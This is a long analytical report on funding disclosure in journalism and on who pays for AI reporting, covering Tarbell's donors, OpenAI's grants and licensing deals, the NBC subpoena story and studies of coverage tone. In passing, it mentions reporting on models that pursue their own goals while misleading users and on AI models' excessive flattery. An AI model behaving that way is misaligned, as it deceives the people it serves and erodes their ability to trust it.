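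The most detailed figures concern government money. *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* reports a May 2022 experiment in which 2,555 Americans saw a series of Twitter posts, some true and some false. Some participants saw the small grey tag that Twitter then used for state-affiliated media, and others saw a fact-check label on false posts.

| Label | Average belief in false posts (1 to 4) | Correctly recalled the label |
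|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | – |
| State-affiliated media, China | 1.99 | 15% |
| State-affiliated media, Serbia | 1.98 | 31% |
| State-affiliated media, no country named | 1.92 | 25% |
| Fact-check | 1.73 | 52% |

The state-media tags had no measurable effect on belief in either true or false posts. Trust in the outlet fell by 0.03 points on a four-point scale, with a margin of error running from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.03. These are averages over everyone who was shown a tag, including the majority who didn't remember it. If only a quarter of people noticed the tag, the effect on them could be about four times as large, so the experiment can't rule out a fall of more than a third of a point in that group. Participants did pay attention to the posts themselves, which 84% could pick from a list.

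### Whether the reader's politics matter

A notice could also raise some readers' trust and lower others'. Suppose a notice names a foundation that half of a story's readers admire and half dislike. If trust rises by 0.3 points in one half and falls by 0.3 in the other, the average doesn't change, and an experiment that reported only the average would miss both effects.

In the Twitter experiment, people who already trusted state media believed false posts more when the posts carried a state-media tag, perhaps because they took the tag as a sign of authority. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main result. Their test on true posts found no difference by party or by people's feelings about China and Serbia. They also cite two later studies in which the country did matter. In one, posts seemed more accurate to people when a tag connected them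 with a democratic government. In the other, tags put people off more when they viewed the country negatively, but only if they noticed the tag.

Naming the outlet has a clearer political effect. For *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018), Gallup and the Knight Foundation showed some readers which outlet had published an article and hid it from others. When readers could see the name, their party loyalties drove their ratings. Nieman Lab reported that articles from Vox, Fox and Breitbart got lower ratings when readers knew the source. With its name hidden, Vox scored about as well as The New York Times and the Associated Press.

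A notice naming George Soros or the Koch family would probably divide readers in much the same way. Many foundations are far less famous. A notice naming the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, which pays for biomedical research and some local science reporting, might mean nothing to most people. The effect of disclosure may therefore depend as much on how well known the funder is as on what it wants.

### Low trust in news generally

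Lincoln cites Bunce's finding that reporters funded by the Gates Foundation fear that audiences see them as compromised. Lincoln also quotes Ferrucci and Nelson's warning that foundations might solve journalism's financial crisis "while exacerbating its long-term credibility crisis".

Trust in the media is low. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) reports that a third of Americans trust the media in Gallup's latest poll, slightly more than last year's record low. The figure was 55% in 1998 and 1999. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that 50% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans trust the media this year.

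Foundation money is unlikely to have caused much of that fall by harming the industry's image, because so few people know about it. It could do more damage if more people knew. Opinions of public service media, another alternative to news funded by advertising, give some idea of what might happen. For its 2026 survey, the Reuters Institute asked about them in 26 countries, and 37% of people thought they had a positive effect on their country, while 22% thought it was negative. GIJN notes that attitudes in the United States, Britain, Germany and Spain varied widely with political ideology. The Reuters Institute survey also found that trust in news had fallen to 37% worldwide, a ten-year low, but neither that figure nor Gallup's comes from a question about who pays for news.

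### What disclosure can cost

If an accurate article about mosquito nets discloses that the Gates Foundation paid for it, a careful reader might look for what it left out, which is the purpose of disclosure. A less careful reader might believe it less than an equally accurate article without the notice. The newsroom would then lose trust for disclosing its grant, while a rival that hid one would not.

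Research on notices about AI use suggests that this cost is real. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which readers found news less credible after learning that AI had written it. It also cites evidence that such notices often fail to make a text less persuasive. If funding notices work the same way, they could reduce a newsroom's credibility without protecting readers from slanted stories.

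The amount of detail in a disclosure seems to matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared one-line and detailed notices about the use of AI in news writing. Trust fell only with the detailed notice, so editors who looked only at trust scores would choose the one-line version. But about two-thirds of participants said they preferred the detailed notice. Both notices led people to check sources more often, and the detailed one had the larger effect.

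A funding notice may reduce trust less than a notice about AI, since a reporter still did the work. Survey respondents across Europe also want the media to disclose funding, according to the European Federation of Journalists.

### A notice on the story or a list on the site

To use a donor page, a reader has to leave the story, find the page and work out which donor paid for which beat. Few people are likely to do this for an article they have just read on a phone. Ha and colleagues found that 68% of respondents got some of their news from social media, where a reader may follow a link to one article and see nothing else on the site. In answer to a separate question, 39% of all respondents said they preferred to follow the local subject they cared about most on television, where a funding notice has to appear on the screen or in the presenter's script.

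A notice on the story reaches more people only if they look at it. Nieman Lab's *Want to build trust with readers?* (2019) reports on University of Texas at Austin research in which a box explaining how a journalist had approached a story improved trust in the outlet. Nieman Lab's *Maybe greater transparency can increase trust in news* (2020) describes a test in which most people skipped a similar box.

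The Trust Project's *New Eye-Tracking Research Confirms Power of Trust Indicators* is more hopeful. The organisation worked with a University of Georgia eye-tracking laboratory and found that people did read such notices, and that the notices increased trust, most of all among people sceptical of news. The Trust Project promotes the Trust Indicators and has trademarked the name, so it had a stake in the result. People may also read more thoroughly in an eye-tracking laboratory than they would at home.

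Design probably explains some of the disagreement. In the Twitter experiment, the fact-check label was blue, larger than the grey state-media tag, and directly under the post, and far more people remembered it. A funding disclosure in small italics at the end of a 2,000-word article is more like the grey tag.

The wording of a disclosure also matters. The Associated Press follows its line about the Walton Family Foundation's support with "The AP is solely responsible for all content," as quoted by Poynter. Ha and colleagues similarly recommend stating who paid and who has editorial control. Trusting News' *How News Works* offers newsrooms a longer version that also explains why local news needs grants, and suggests putting it in an editor's note or linking to it from the story.

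None of these models discloses what the funder wants. A viewer of "Pension Peril" who knew that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation had paid for the series, but not that Arnold was financing campaigns to cut pensions, would have had little reason to be wary. Ha and colleagues offer wording for secret donors that credits the intermediary "on behalf of an anonymized donor". Readers learn from this that somebody paid, but they can't do anything with that information.

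A short notice could state the funder's interest in one clause, such as "which also campaigns for lower public pensions", and link to a page with the amount, dates and terms of the grant. This would suit the minority in the AI study who preferred one-line notices, most of whom still wanted details available on request. It might also reduce trust more than the usual wording, but for a reason relevant to the story.

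Donor lists are still worth publishing even if most readers don't use them, because reporters and researchers use such records, as Sirota did with the Arnold grant. A notice on one story can't show that the same foundation pays for half the newsroom, and it may disappear when another outlet republishes the article. Newsrooms therefore need both donor lists and notices on individual stories. In the 2015 survey, only just over half of the commercial outlets named their funders or partners in the story or in notes beside it.

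### Trust and trustworthiness

Surveys and label experiments measure trust, which is readers' willingness to believe a newsroom. They don't measure trustworthiness, which is whether the newsroom deserves to be believed. Even if every respondent in the white paper's survey had preferred foundation-funded news, that would not show whether the foundations had changed the news.

Readers may trust reporting even when a payer has influenced it. Reuter and Zitzewitz found that savers acted on personal finance magazines' recommendations, although advertising had probably influenced some of those recommendations. A survey of satisfied subscribers wouldn't have revealed this influence, because subscribers see the funds a magazine praised but not the ones it passed over.

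Trust can also depend on the source's name instead of the content. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users true or false news messages, attributed either to BBC News or to no source. The BBC's name made the messages more credible, although the BBC had nothing to do with the false ones. A name can also lower trust, as when readers marked down a Vox article that they would have rated highly without its label.

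A newsroom therefore shouldn't judge its disclosures by whether trust goes up. A better test would be whether a notice helps readers tell funded stories that independent reviewers found sound from those they found slanted. In a test of this kind on Twitter, the fact-check label reduced belief in false posts without measurably changing belief in true ones. A funding notice is much less specific, because a newsroom puts the same words on its best grant-funded story and its worst. To tell them apart, somebody has to check the reporting itself, including whom the reporter interviewed and what the story left out.

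## Who pays for reporting on AI

Some philanthropists who fund reporting on artificial intelligence fear it could cause a catastrophe. Others worry more about surveillance and the power of technology companies. Both groups mostly pay journalists to cover AI. AI companies also pay news organisations, but mostly to get newsrooms to use AI or to license their articles.

### The Tarbell Center's programmes

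The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an intermediary in San Francisco, has trained journalists and paid for their work since 2022. In *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, Tani (2026) describes it as close to the AI safety movement, which is made up of researchers, donors and campaigners who want to reduce the dangers of advanced AI.

The Tarbell Center's main programme is a one-year fellowship. According to the center's *Fellowship*, fellows take a three-month remote course, with guest lectures and graded assignments, and then spend nine months reporting for a newsroom. Past hosts include CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review. Fellows earn between $75,000 and $120,000, and senior fellows, who have at least seven years' experience, earn up to $135,000. Tarbell tests and interviews candidates before newsrooms interview them.

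Tarbell also gives grants for individual stories. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) describes a round last June that offered freelancers and staff reporters between $1,000 and $20,000. The round covered six subjects, including the companies building the most advanced models, AI in governments and armies, and the effect of AI on jobs.

Experienced writers can apply for residencies, which give them time for longer work. Shakeel Hashim, a former Economist news editor and 2024 resident, stayed on to run Transformer, Tarbell's publication about AI. In *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a 2025 appeal to donors on Manifund, Tarbell said Transformer had more than 6,000 subscribers and should become the definitive source on AI for "key decision-makers". It also hoped to support 10,000 AI stories at major outlets by 2030.

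### Where Tarbell's money comes from

Manifund, a website where donors fund AI safety and other projects, runs a database of AI safety grants called Trace. Its entry for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism lists 17 grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026, totaling $25,993,457.

| Funder | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 3 | $2,110,000 | 8% |
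| EA Infrastructure Fund | 1 | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven other donors | 7 | $39,193 | 0.2% |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn co-founded Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute, and invested early in Anthropic, a leading AI company. The EA Infrastructure Fund supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes.

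This is a lot of money for coverage of one subject. It is about three-quarters of the total that Nisbet and colleagues counted over six years for all national single-subject news nonprofits in the United States, before adjusting for inflation.

Trace draws on public sources, so it misses some gifts. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists seven donors that Trace doesn't, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but it doesn't include amounts. If the seven had given $1 million in total, Coefficient Giving's share would fall only to about 86%. The guide also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund where Trace lists Tallinn, because the fund handles his donations. Combining the two lists would therefore count the same money twice.

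The total in Trace also includes $28,650 that Tarbell returned in September 2026, when it gave back all the donations it had received through Manifund because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. One of these gifts was $10,000 recommended by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Tarbell's reporters had interviewed him for several stories, and he wrote on Manifund that their questions were often critical and their articles more accurate than most. His praise is informed, but he was both a source for these reporters and a donor to the organisation that paid them.

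The money Tarbell returned was about 0.1% of its recorded income, but it could lose most of its programmes if it fell out with Coefficient Giving. This dependence matters less at CBS News or Time, where a fellow is one of many reporters and the newsroom would survive if the placement ended.

### What the funders want

In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of Time, described the organization's view that AI could speed up science and economic growth but "could also pose some unprecedented risks". She called this a common-sense view that leaders of all political persuasions share.

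Many people would agree with her statement, which doesn't commit the foundation to any particular law. But the foundation also pays for work on policy. Tani cites a 2023 Politico report that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created", was funding fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Democratic senators. Open Philanthropy listed an early $575,000 grant for the Tarbell fellowship under building the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks. So it had a reason to support journalism about AI other than the usual one of keeping the public informed.

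The Future of Life Institute is more explicit about policy. Its mission, as quoted in Purdue University's *Future of Life Institute*, is to steer powerful technologies "away from extreme, large-scale risks and towards benefiting life". In 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

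The Future of Life Institute's grant to Tarbell pays for reporting on "current & future harms from AI", according to the institute's *Tarbell* (2025). Its examples are broader and include lobbying, the inner workings of AI companies and articles that explain complicated topics. Still, a reporter who wanted to show that an AI system had made a hospital safer would find the wording less inviting than one who wanted to show the opposite. Like some of the Gates Foundation's grant descriptions, this one favours a kind of story as well as a subject.

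Tarbell set out its own views on AI in the 2025 appeal. It thought advanced AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years and might bring mass unemployment, terrorism with AI-designed biological weapons, or AI systems that people can't control. It wanted newsrooms to treat AI with "at least the urgency" of climate change, and every major newsroom to have a team that understood the risks. It blamed poor coverage partly on journalists' scepticism about such dangers, and thought they were sceptical largely because they hadn't engaged with the evidence.

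That diagnosis may be right about many journalists, but it is awkward for an organisation that selects and trains reporters, because some people who have studied the same evidence remain sceptical. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell says on its website that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Tarbell could follow that rule in good faith and still choose few sceptics if its assessors tended to see worry about AI as a sign of understanding it.

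### What Tarbell and Transformer promise

Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that the fellows and their newsrooms have "total autonomy" and that Tarbell never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company said the fellows answer to the newsrooms' editors. Coefficient Giving says it has no part in decisions about coverage.

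*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell's work and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000, twice the threshold in the INN standard, and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support.

These promises cover the nine months a fellow spends in a newsroom better than the three-month course beforehand. Tarbell designs the course, chooses the speakers and marks the assignments. Reporters benefit from training in a technical subject, and someone has to choose the content. But if journalists absorb a funder's outlook without being told to, as Bunce suggested, a funder is more likely to influence them through a course than through an order to an editor.

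According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, last updated in September 2025, the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, and funders don't choose stories, see them before publication or influence their "content, conclusions, or framing". The policy also bars advertising and sponsorship, and staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover.

The policy begins with Transformer's view that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to developing AI that would radically change it, and that such technology might pose risks to society as a whole. Transformer says it covers AI "through that lens", but it does not claim to know how likely this scenario is, and it promises a range of opinions.

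Readers rarely get such a clear account of where a publication stands. The account also suggests that Coefficient Giving selects publications rather than interfering with them, since it is supporting one whose framing is close to its own.

Transformer's policy is to disclose its funding when it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. Under that policy, it could quote a researcher whose organisation depends on Coefficient Giving without mentioning the connection. Schwab found that NPR relied on the Gates Foundation's grantees in a similar way. AI safety is a much smaller field than global health, and Coefficient Giving funds a good deal of it, so this gap in the policy could often matter. Transformer's rules on reporters' personal conflicts cover romantic and financial relationships but not friendships.

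### The grants to NPR

In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give newsrooms and other media projects at least $10 million by the end of 2027. A year earlier it had planned to test the idea with $500,000. Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, Abu-Fadel reports, though some could be worth millions. An outlet could use one to open a funded desk, which Tarbell's earlier grants for single stories were too small to support.

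The first two grants involve NPR. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that $250,000 goes to the network's Power and Influence team. At the salaries Tarbell pays its own fellows, that would employ two or three reporters for a year. The team will use the money to expand its coverage of how AI affects politics and who profits from it, according to Editor & Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*. NPR cut two climate jobs earlier this year. The two decisions may have had unrelated reasons, but a network short of money will find it easier to expand its coverage of a subject when a funder offers to pay for it.

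The other grant, of $480,000, goes to "Machine Gods", a twice-weekly video show made in partnership with NPR. Its presenters, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, previously hosted the technology podcast "Hard Fork". Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through his newsletter, Platformer, and Roose said that Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions there. Both journalists were already well known for covering AI, so the grant can't explain why they cover the subject, though it may help to explain how they can offer the show free.

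Tarbell's priorities for the fund include AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, policy in the United States, Britain and the European Union, AI incidents, jobs, China, and AI's "transformative potential". The last could include stories about AI's benefits, and none of the priorities requires stories to reach a particular conclusion. But the list does not include philanthropic funding of AI policy. An investigation of Coefficient Giving's influence in Washington might qualify as a story about lobbying, although Abu-Fadel mentions only AI companies and political groups aligned with them when describing the priorities.

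If the new fund draws on Tarbell's donors in the same proportions as Tarbell's past income did, about $220,000 of the Power and Influence team's $250,000 comes from Coefficient Giving. A listener told only that Tarbell supports the team would have to look up Tarbell's funders and calculate Coefficient Giving's share.

### Funders who worry about other harms

Other philanthropists pay for coverage of AI without sharing Tarbell's emphasis on catastrophe. The Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that funds reporting, began its fifth AI Accountability Fellowship in September. The nine fellows come from countries including Malawi, India, Jordan and Colombia, and each receives up to $25,000 over ten months, according to the center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. Together they will get at most $225,000, less than Tarbell gave one team at NPR.

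The Pulitzer Center uses "AI accountability" to mean investigating what AI is doing to people now and who is responsible. The fellows will look at the construction of data centres and other infrastructure, the models that governments use to make decisions, and surveillance. The center also accuses large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting "inevitability and extinction narratives". On that view, the companies use talk of human extinction to their advantage, and a reporter who took it at face value would be helping them.

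Tarbell also uses the word "accountability", but often to mean holding companies to their own safety commitments and exposing their lobbying against regulation. Both organisations would welcome an investigation of a company that hid a dangerous fault in its model. They might disagree about a story on whether future systems could escape human control. Tarbell would probably see it as badly needed, while the Pulitzer Center might see it as a distraction from reporting on, for example, a data centre that is using up a town's water.

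The Pulitzer Center's fellows must now also produce an impact plan setting out who could use their findings and how to reach them. They will attend workshops with campaigning and community groups on how to hold the makers of AI systems to account, and then meet earlier grantees at a festival in Barcelona. The Center is open about its purpose, and past fellows' work contributed to legislation in Brazil. It also asks reporters to think about the effect of an investigation before they know what they will find, as the Gates-funded programme for development reporting did.

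The fellowship's funders include the MacArthur and Ford foundations, Luminate, Omidyar Network and Humanity AI, a joint fund of several foundations. Humanity AI gave the Pulitzer Center $500,000 this year to help journalists report on AI "with skill, nuance, and impact", according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI* gives the fund's aim as AI that "puts people first" and shows that it also paid for policy research and civic education in the same round. Like Coefficient Giving, these foundations fund journalism on a subject where they also want to change policy.

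Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation, also pays reporters directly. In January Omidyar Network (2026) named nine freelance journalists who would spend six months reporting largely on "the power dynamics driving the AI revolution", including the concentration of power over how AI is governed. *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism website, lists the terms as $8,000 a month plus $2,000 for travel, in return for one published story a month. The reporters keep full editorial control and get access to Omidyar Network's staff, grantees and partners. This access could save a freelancer weeks of looking for sources, but it could also lead several reporters to the same people.

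### Money from AI companies

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the most visible corporate funder. It has supported local news through two intermediaries, the Lenfest Institute and the American Journalism Project, and most of this money is for using AI.

The Lenfest programme began in October 2024 with $10 million and backing from OpenAI and Microsoft. It first paid for AI adoption projects at five news organisations, including The Philadelphia Inquirer, The Seattle Times and Newsday (Deck, 2024). In September 2026 OpenAI alone added another $10 million (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). Half of that is credits for OpenAI's own services. Credits probably cost the company less than the same amount in cash, and they may turn newsrooms into customers.

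In 2023, OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project $5 million and up to $5 million more in credits. The project's Product & AI Studio helps local newsrooms experiment with AI and share what they learn. In *From experimentation to action*, Ouimette describes the studio's aim as the responsible and strategic use of AI.

| Payer | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center | NPR's Power and Influence team | $250,000 | Reporting on AI |
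| Tarbell Center | "Machine Gods" | $480,000 | Reporting on AI |
| Humanity AI | Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Reporting on AI |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Lenfest Institute, 2024 | $10m | Using AI |
| OpenAI | Lenfest Institute, 2026 | $10m, half in credits | Using AI |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project, 2023 | $5m, plus up to $5m in credits | Using AI |

A Lenfest fellow might build a tool that searches a newspaper's archive or transcribes council meetings. That work needn't affect what the paper's technology reporter writes about OpenAI, but the paper's managers know who paid for the tool. Money for tools, like the advertising in Reuter and Zitzewitz's study, may create a conflict of interest even though it doesn't pay for coverage.

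Some of OpenAI's other payments support journalism more generally. Under an agreement announced in 2025, it paid for Axios to open local newsletters in four more cities. It has also given money to journalism schools, including $395,000 for an ethics programme at New York University. A newsletter on Pittsburgh's schools and restaurants gives OpenAI little chance to influence coverage of AI, but the same management runs Axios's national reporting, which covers OpenAI closely.

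OpenAI went further when it bought TBPN, a daily talk show about technology and business. Unlike the Lenfest money, the purchase funds coverage of AI itself. TBPN's staff work for a company whose products and competitors they discuss, while a newsroom with a grant can decline the next one. Even if an owner promises editorial independence, it still appoints the people responsible for maintaining it.

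The largest sums come from licensing deals, in which AI companies pay publishers to use their articles to train models or answer users' questions. OpenAI has signed deals with publishers including the Associated Press, News Corp, Time and Vox Media. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in 2024 that News Corp's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits. That is nearly ten times the total funding Trace records for Tarbell.

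A licensing deal is a sale rather than a gift, and the publisher may be in a strong enough position to sue if the AI company takes its articles without paying. But a publisher that comes to depend on the income has a reason to care about the next contract, much as a nonprofit cares about getting its grant renewed. The amounts and conditions are often secret, so readers know less about these payments than about Tarbell's.

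Several newsrooms receive money or staff from both sides. The Seattle Times was among the first recipients of the Lenfest programme and is also a Tarbell partner newsroom. Time and The Verge, which Vox Media owns, have hosted Tarbell fellows while their owners had licensing deals with OpenAI. Capital B, a nonprofit newsroom for Black communities, gets help from the American Journalism Project's AI studio, and one of its reporters is a Pulitzer Center fellow this year. These payments wouldn't necessarily cancel out, because a Tarbell fellow affects which AI stories a newsroom can afford to report, while a licensing deal gives its managers a reason to worry about a particular company's reaction. Still, an editor might feel freer because no single payer dominates.

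## AI-risk coverage: what the evidence shows so far

Researchers have measured in some detail how newspapers cover AI, but they haven't tested whether Tarbell or any other funder has changed that coverage. The public argument about Tarbell's influence grew largely out of one dispute over a story about OpenAI's lawyers.

### The NBC News dispute

In 2025, during a court battle with Elon Musk over its move away from its nonprofit origins, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* reports that OpenAI's leaders seemed to believe Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were behind its critics. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, describes a man coming to Tyler Johnston's home one August evening to serve papers. Johnston is the only employee of a watchdog called The Midas Project. According to Krietzberg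 (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode, an AI safety nonprofit, and Nathan Calvin, who works there. In October Calvin publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played the subpoenas down as routine fact-finding.

That month, NBC News published a story by a Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's legal tactics. One of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, also funds Tarbell, but the article didn't at first mention the connection. NBC quietly added a disclosure after OpenAI complained privately. According to Tani, OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself.

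If the institute's grant were spread evenly over all Tarbell's recorded income since 2022, it would cover about $600 of a $100,000 salary, so it seems unlikely that the money bought the story. But the institute was a party to the conflict NBC was describing, so readers had good reason to want to know that it also helped fund the reporter's employer, and NBC should have told them from the start. According to the Washington Examiner, NBC explained in the note that Tarbell pays the fellow's salary and that the institute partly funds Tarbell. The Examiner doesn't say whether the note mentioned Coefficient Giving, which supplies most of Tarbell's money and has also funded the institute.

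OpenAI was asking its nonprofit critics much the same question. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes the company's lawyer Ann O'Leary, who complained that they kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them". The question is fair, since readers would see a story about OpenAI differently if a rival had paid for it, but it also shifts attention from what the company did to who is describing it. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, accused OpenAI of trying to "discredit independent reporting instead of addressing the factual findings". OpenAI declined to comment to Tani.

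The public would have heard about the subpoenas without the fellow. Puck published Krietzberg's account on 14 October, The Verge published Field's six days later, and Gizmodo credits the San Francisco Standard with an earlier report. The Verge has hosted Tarbell fellows and the Standard is now one of Tarbell's partner newsrooms, so these outlets aren't a perfectly independent comparison. Still, a story that several newsrooms pursue is probably news by ordinary standards. NBC's grant-funded reporter may have added details or brought the story to more people, but wasn't alone in putting it on the agenda.

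### The argument over placed reporters

People who want AI development to go faster, whom Tani calls accelerationists, say that newsrooms are in effect accepting free labour and tilting coverage toward one ideology. Tani doesn't go that far, and thinks the fellows have produced interesting work and real scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. But he advises editors to "think twice" before taking in reporters whose outside funder has a view on one of the world's biggest stories, when trust in the media is so low. His own employer, Semafor, took on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

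The Examiner tried to show a pattern in the coverage by reviewing articles from the 2025 fellows. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. The fellows had written about chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bias in AI models, data centres' energy use, and models that pursue their own goals while misleading users. The Examiner also noted that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing large layoffs. Donor funding can let a newsroom add a reporter on the donor's subject even while it cuts other staff.

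The review has much the same weakness as the Media Research Center's count of AP's climate stories. The Examiner gives no totals and doesn't compare the fellows with other reporters at Bloomberg, Time or NBC, who were presumably writing about deepfakes and data centres too. Its examples also don't support the charge well. Only the last, about models that mislead their users, is close to the fear of losing control of AI that distinguishes Tarbell's main funders. Critics who think talk of catastrophe helps the technology companies would have chosen most of the others. The Examiner itself offers another explanation for negative stories, that readers click on them more.

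The Examiner also found some stories favourable to AI. In October 2025 the fellow at the South China Morning Post reported that AI had made a Chinese technology firm's research more efficient. A few days later the same fellow covered a study suggesting that AI models' excessive flattery could harm people's mental health. The Examiner treats the second story as undercutting the first, but a reporter with no grant might easily have written both in the same week.

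Coefficient Giving told Tani that it had "every reason to believe" Tarbell and the newsrooms kept to standards that produce fair coverage. People familiar with the arrangement at three of the host newsrooms would not discuss it on the record. An executive at another outlet that has worked with Tarbell said OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". A leading thinker on the ethics of nonprofit media declined to comment to Tani because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

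This evidence does not establish whether placements change coverage. The critics have shown a conflict of interest in one story and produced a list of topics, and the defenders have described their rules. A comparison with AI coverage in general would help.

### How much AI news there is, and how dark

AI was becoming a bigger story before Tarbell placed many reporters. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles for those with at least one AI term and one risk term. The share of articles with both rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a sharp increase after 2022. This test is loose, because an article on chip stocks that mentions investment risk could pass it, but that alone can't explain a 25-fold rise. The Journal is not among the host newsrooms that Tani and the Examiner name.

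Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, used the Media Cloud database to study coverage by more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026. About 10% of stories mentioned AI, and about 2% mentioned climate change.

Coverage has also become more negative. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles published in the first half of 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 countries and territories. Sanchis did the analysis for CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for communications departments.

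| CARMA's measure of AI coverage | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive articles | 57% | 47% |
| Negative articles | 13% | 28% |
| Mentions of risk, as a share of all mentions of risks or opportunities | 28% | 33% |

*AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) reports CARMA's review of another 3,481 articles from the next quarter, when fear overtook excitement for the first time, by 38% to 32%. A newsroom's AI stories would therefore probably have been gloomier after a fellow arrived in September 2025 than before, regardless of who was paying.

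American coverage of AI is more negative than most, but so is American news in general. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, all published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to assess each article's tone and the lesson it implied, and human readers checked a sample of the lessons.

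Piper and Pearman estimated that 33% of the North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere. But AI articles in North America were negative less often than the region's articles on other subjects, 41% of which were negative. North American AI articles were also 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to imply a lesson about caution. The gap was five points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. A fellow at an American newspaper would match the regional average if a third of their AI stories were negative.

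Tone also depends on the assignment. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that of 498 Danish articles about companies' use of AI, 47% were positive and 21% were negative. A reporter who covers how businesses adopt AI will tend to seem more positive than one who covers lawsuits against chatbot makers, even if both are equally fair.

### Which risks get covered, and who gets quoted

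Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, come closest to measuring what Tarbell's critics care about. They collected articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, used a language model to summarise every AI harm the articles described, and sorted the harms into seven categories. On 300 harms that people had already classified, the model scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

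| Kind of risk | Share of US articles |
|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 37.3% |
| Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and targeted manipulation | 31.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% |
| Safety, failures and limits of AI systems | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% |

An article could fall into several categories. The safety category covers everything from unreliable chatbots to human extinction. Within it, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about systems that don't work well, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. This counts against the idea that such stories are tied to one political side or one donor. But the sample excludes paywalled articles, so it probably misses much of what Tarbell hosts such as Bloomberg and The Information publish.

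Elite American newspapers seem to concentrate on the present. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) analysed three high-profile dailies and found that their tone was cautious and that they paid more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculation about the future. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal most often discussed effects on society and the economy. But catastrophe does appear in ordinary coverage. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons were a common theme in the three newspapers it describes.

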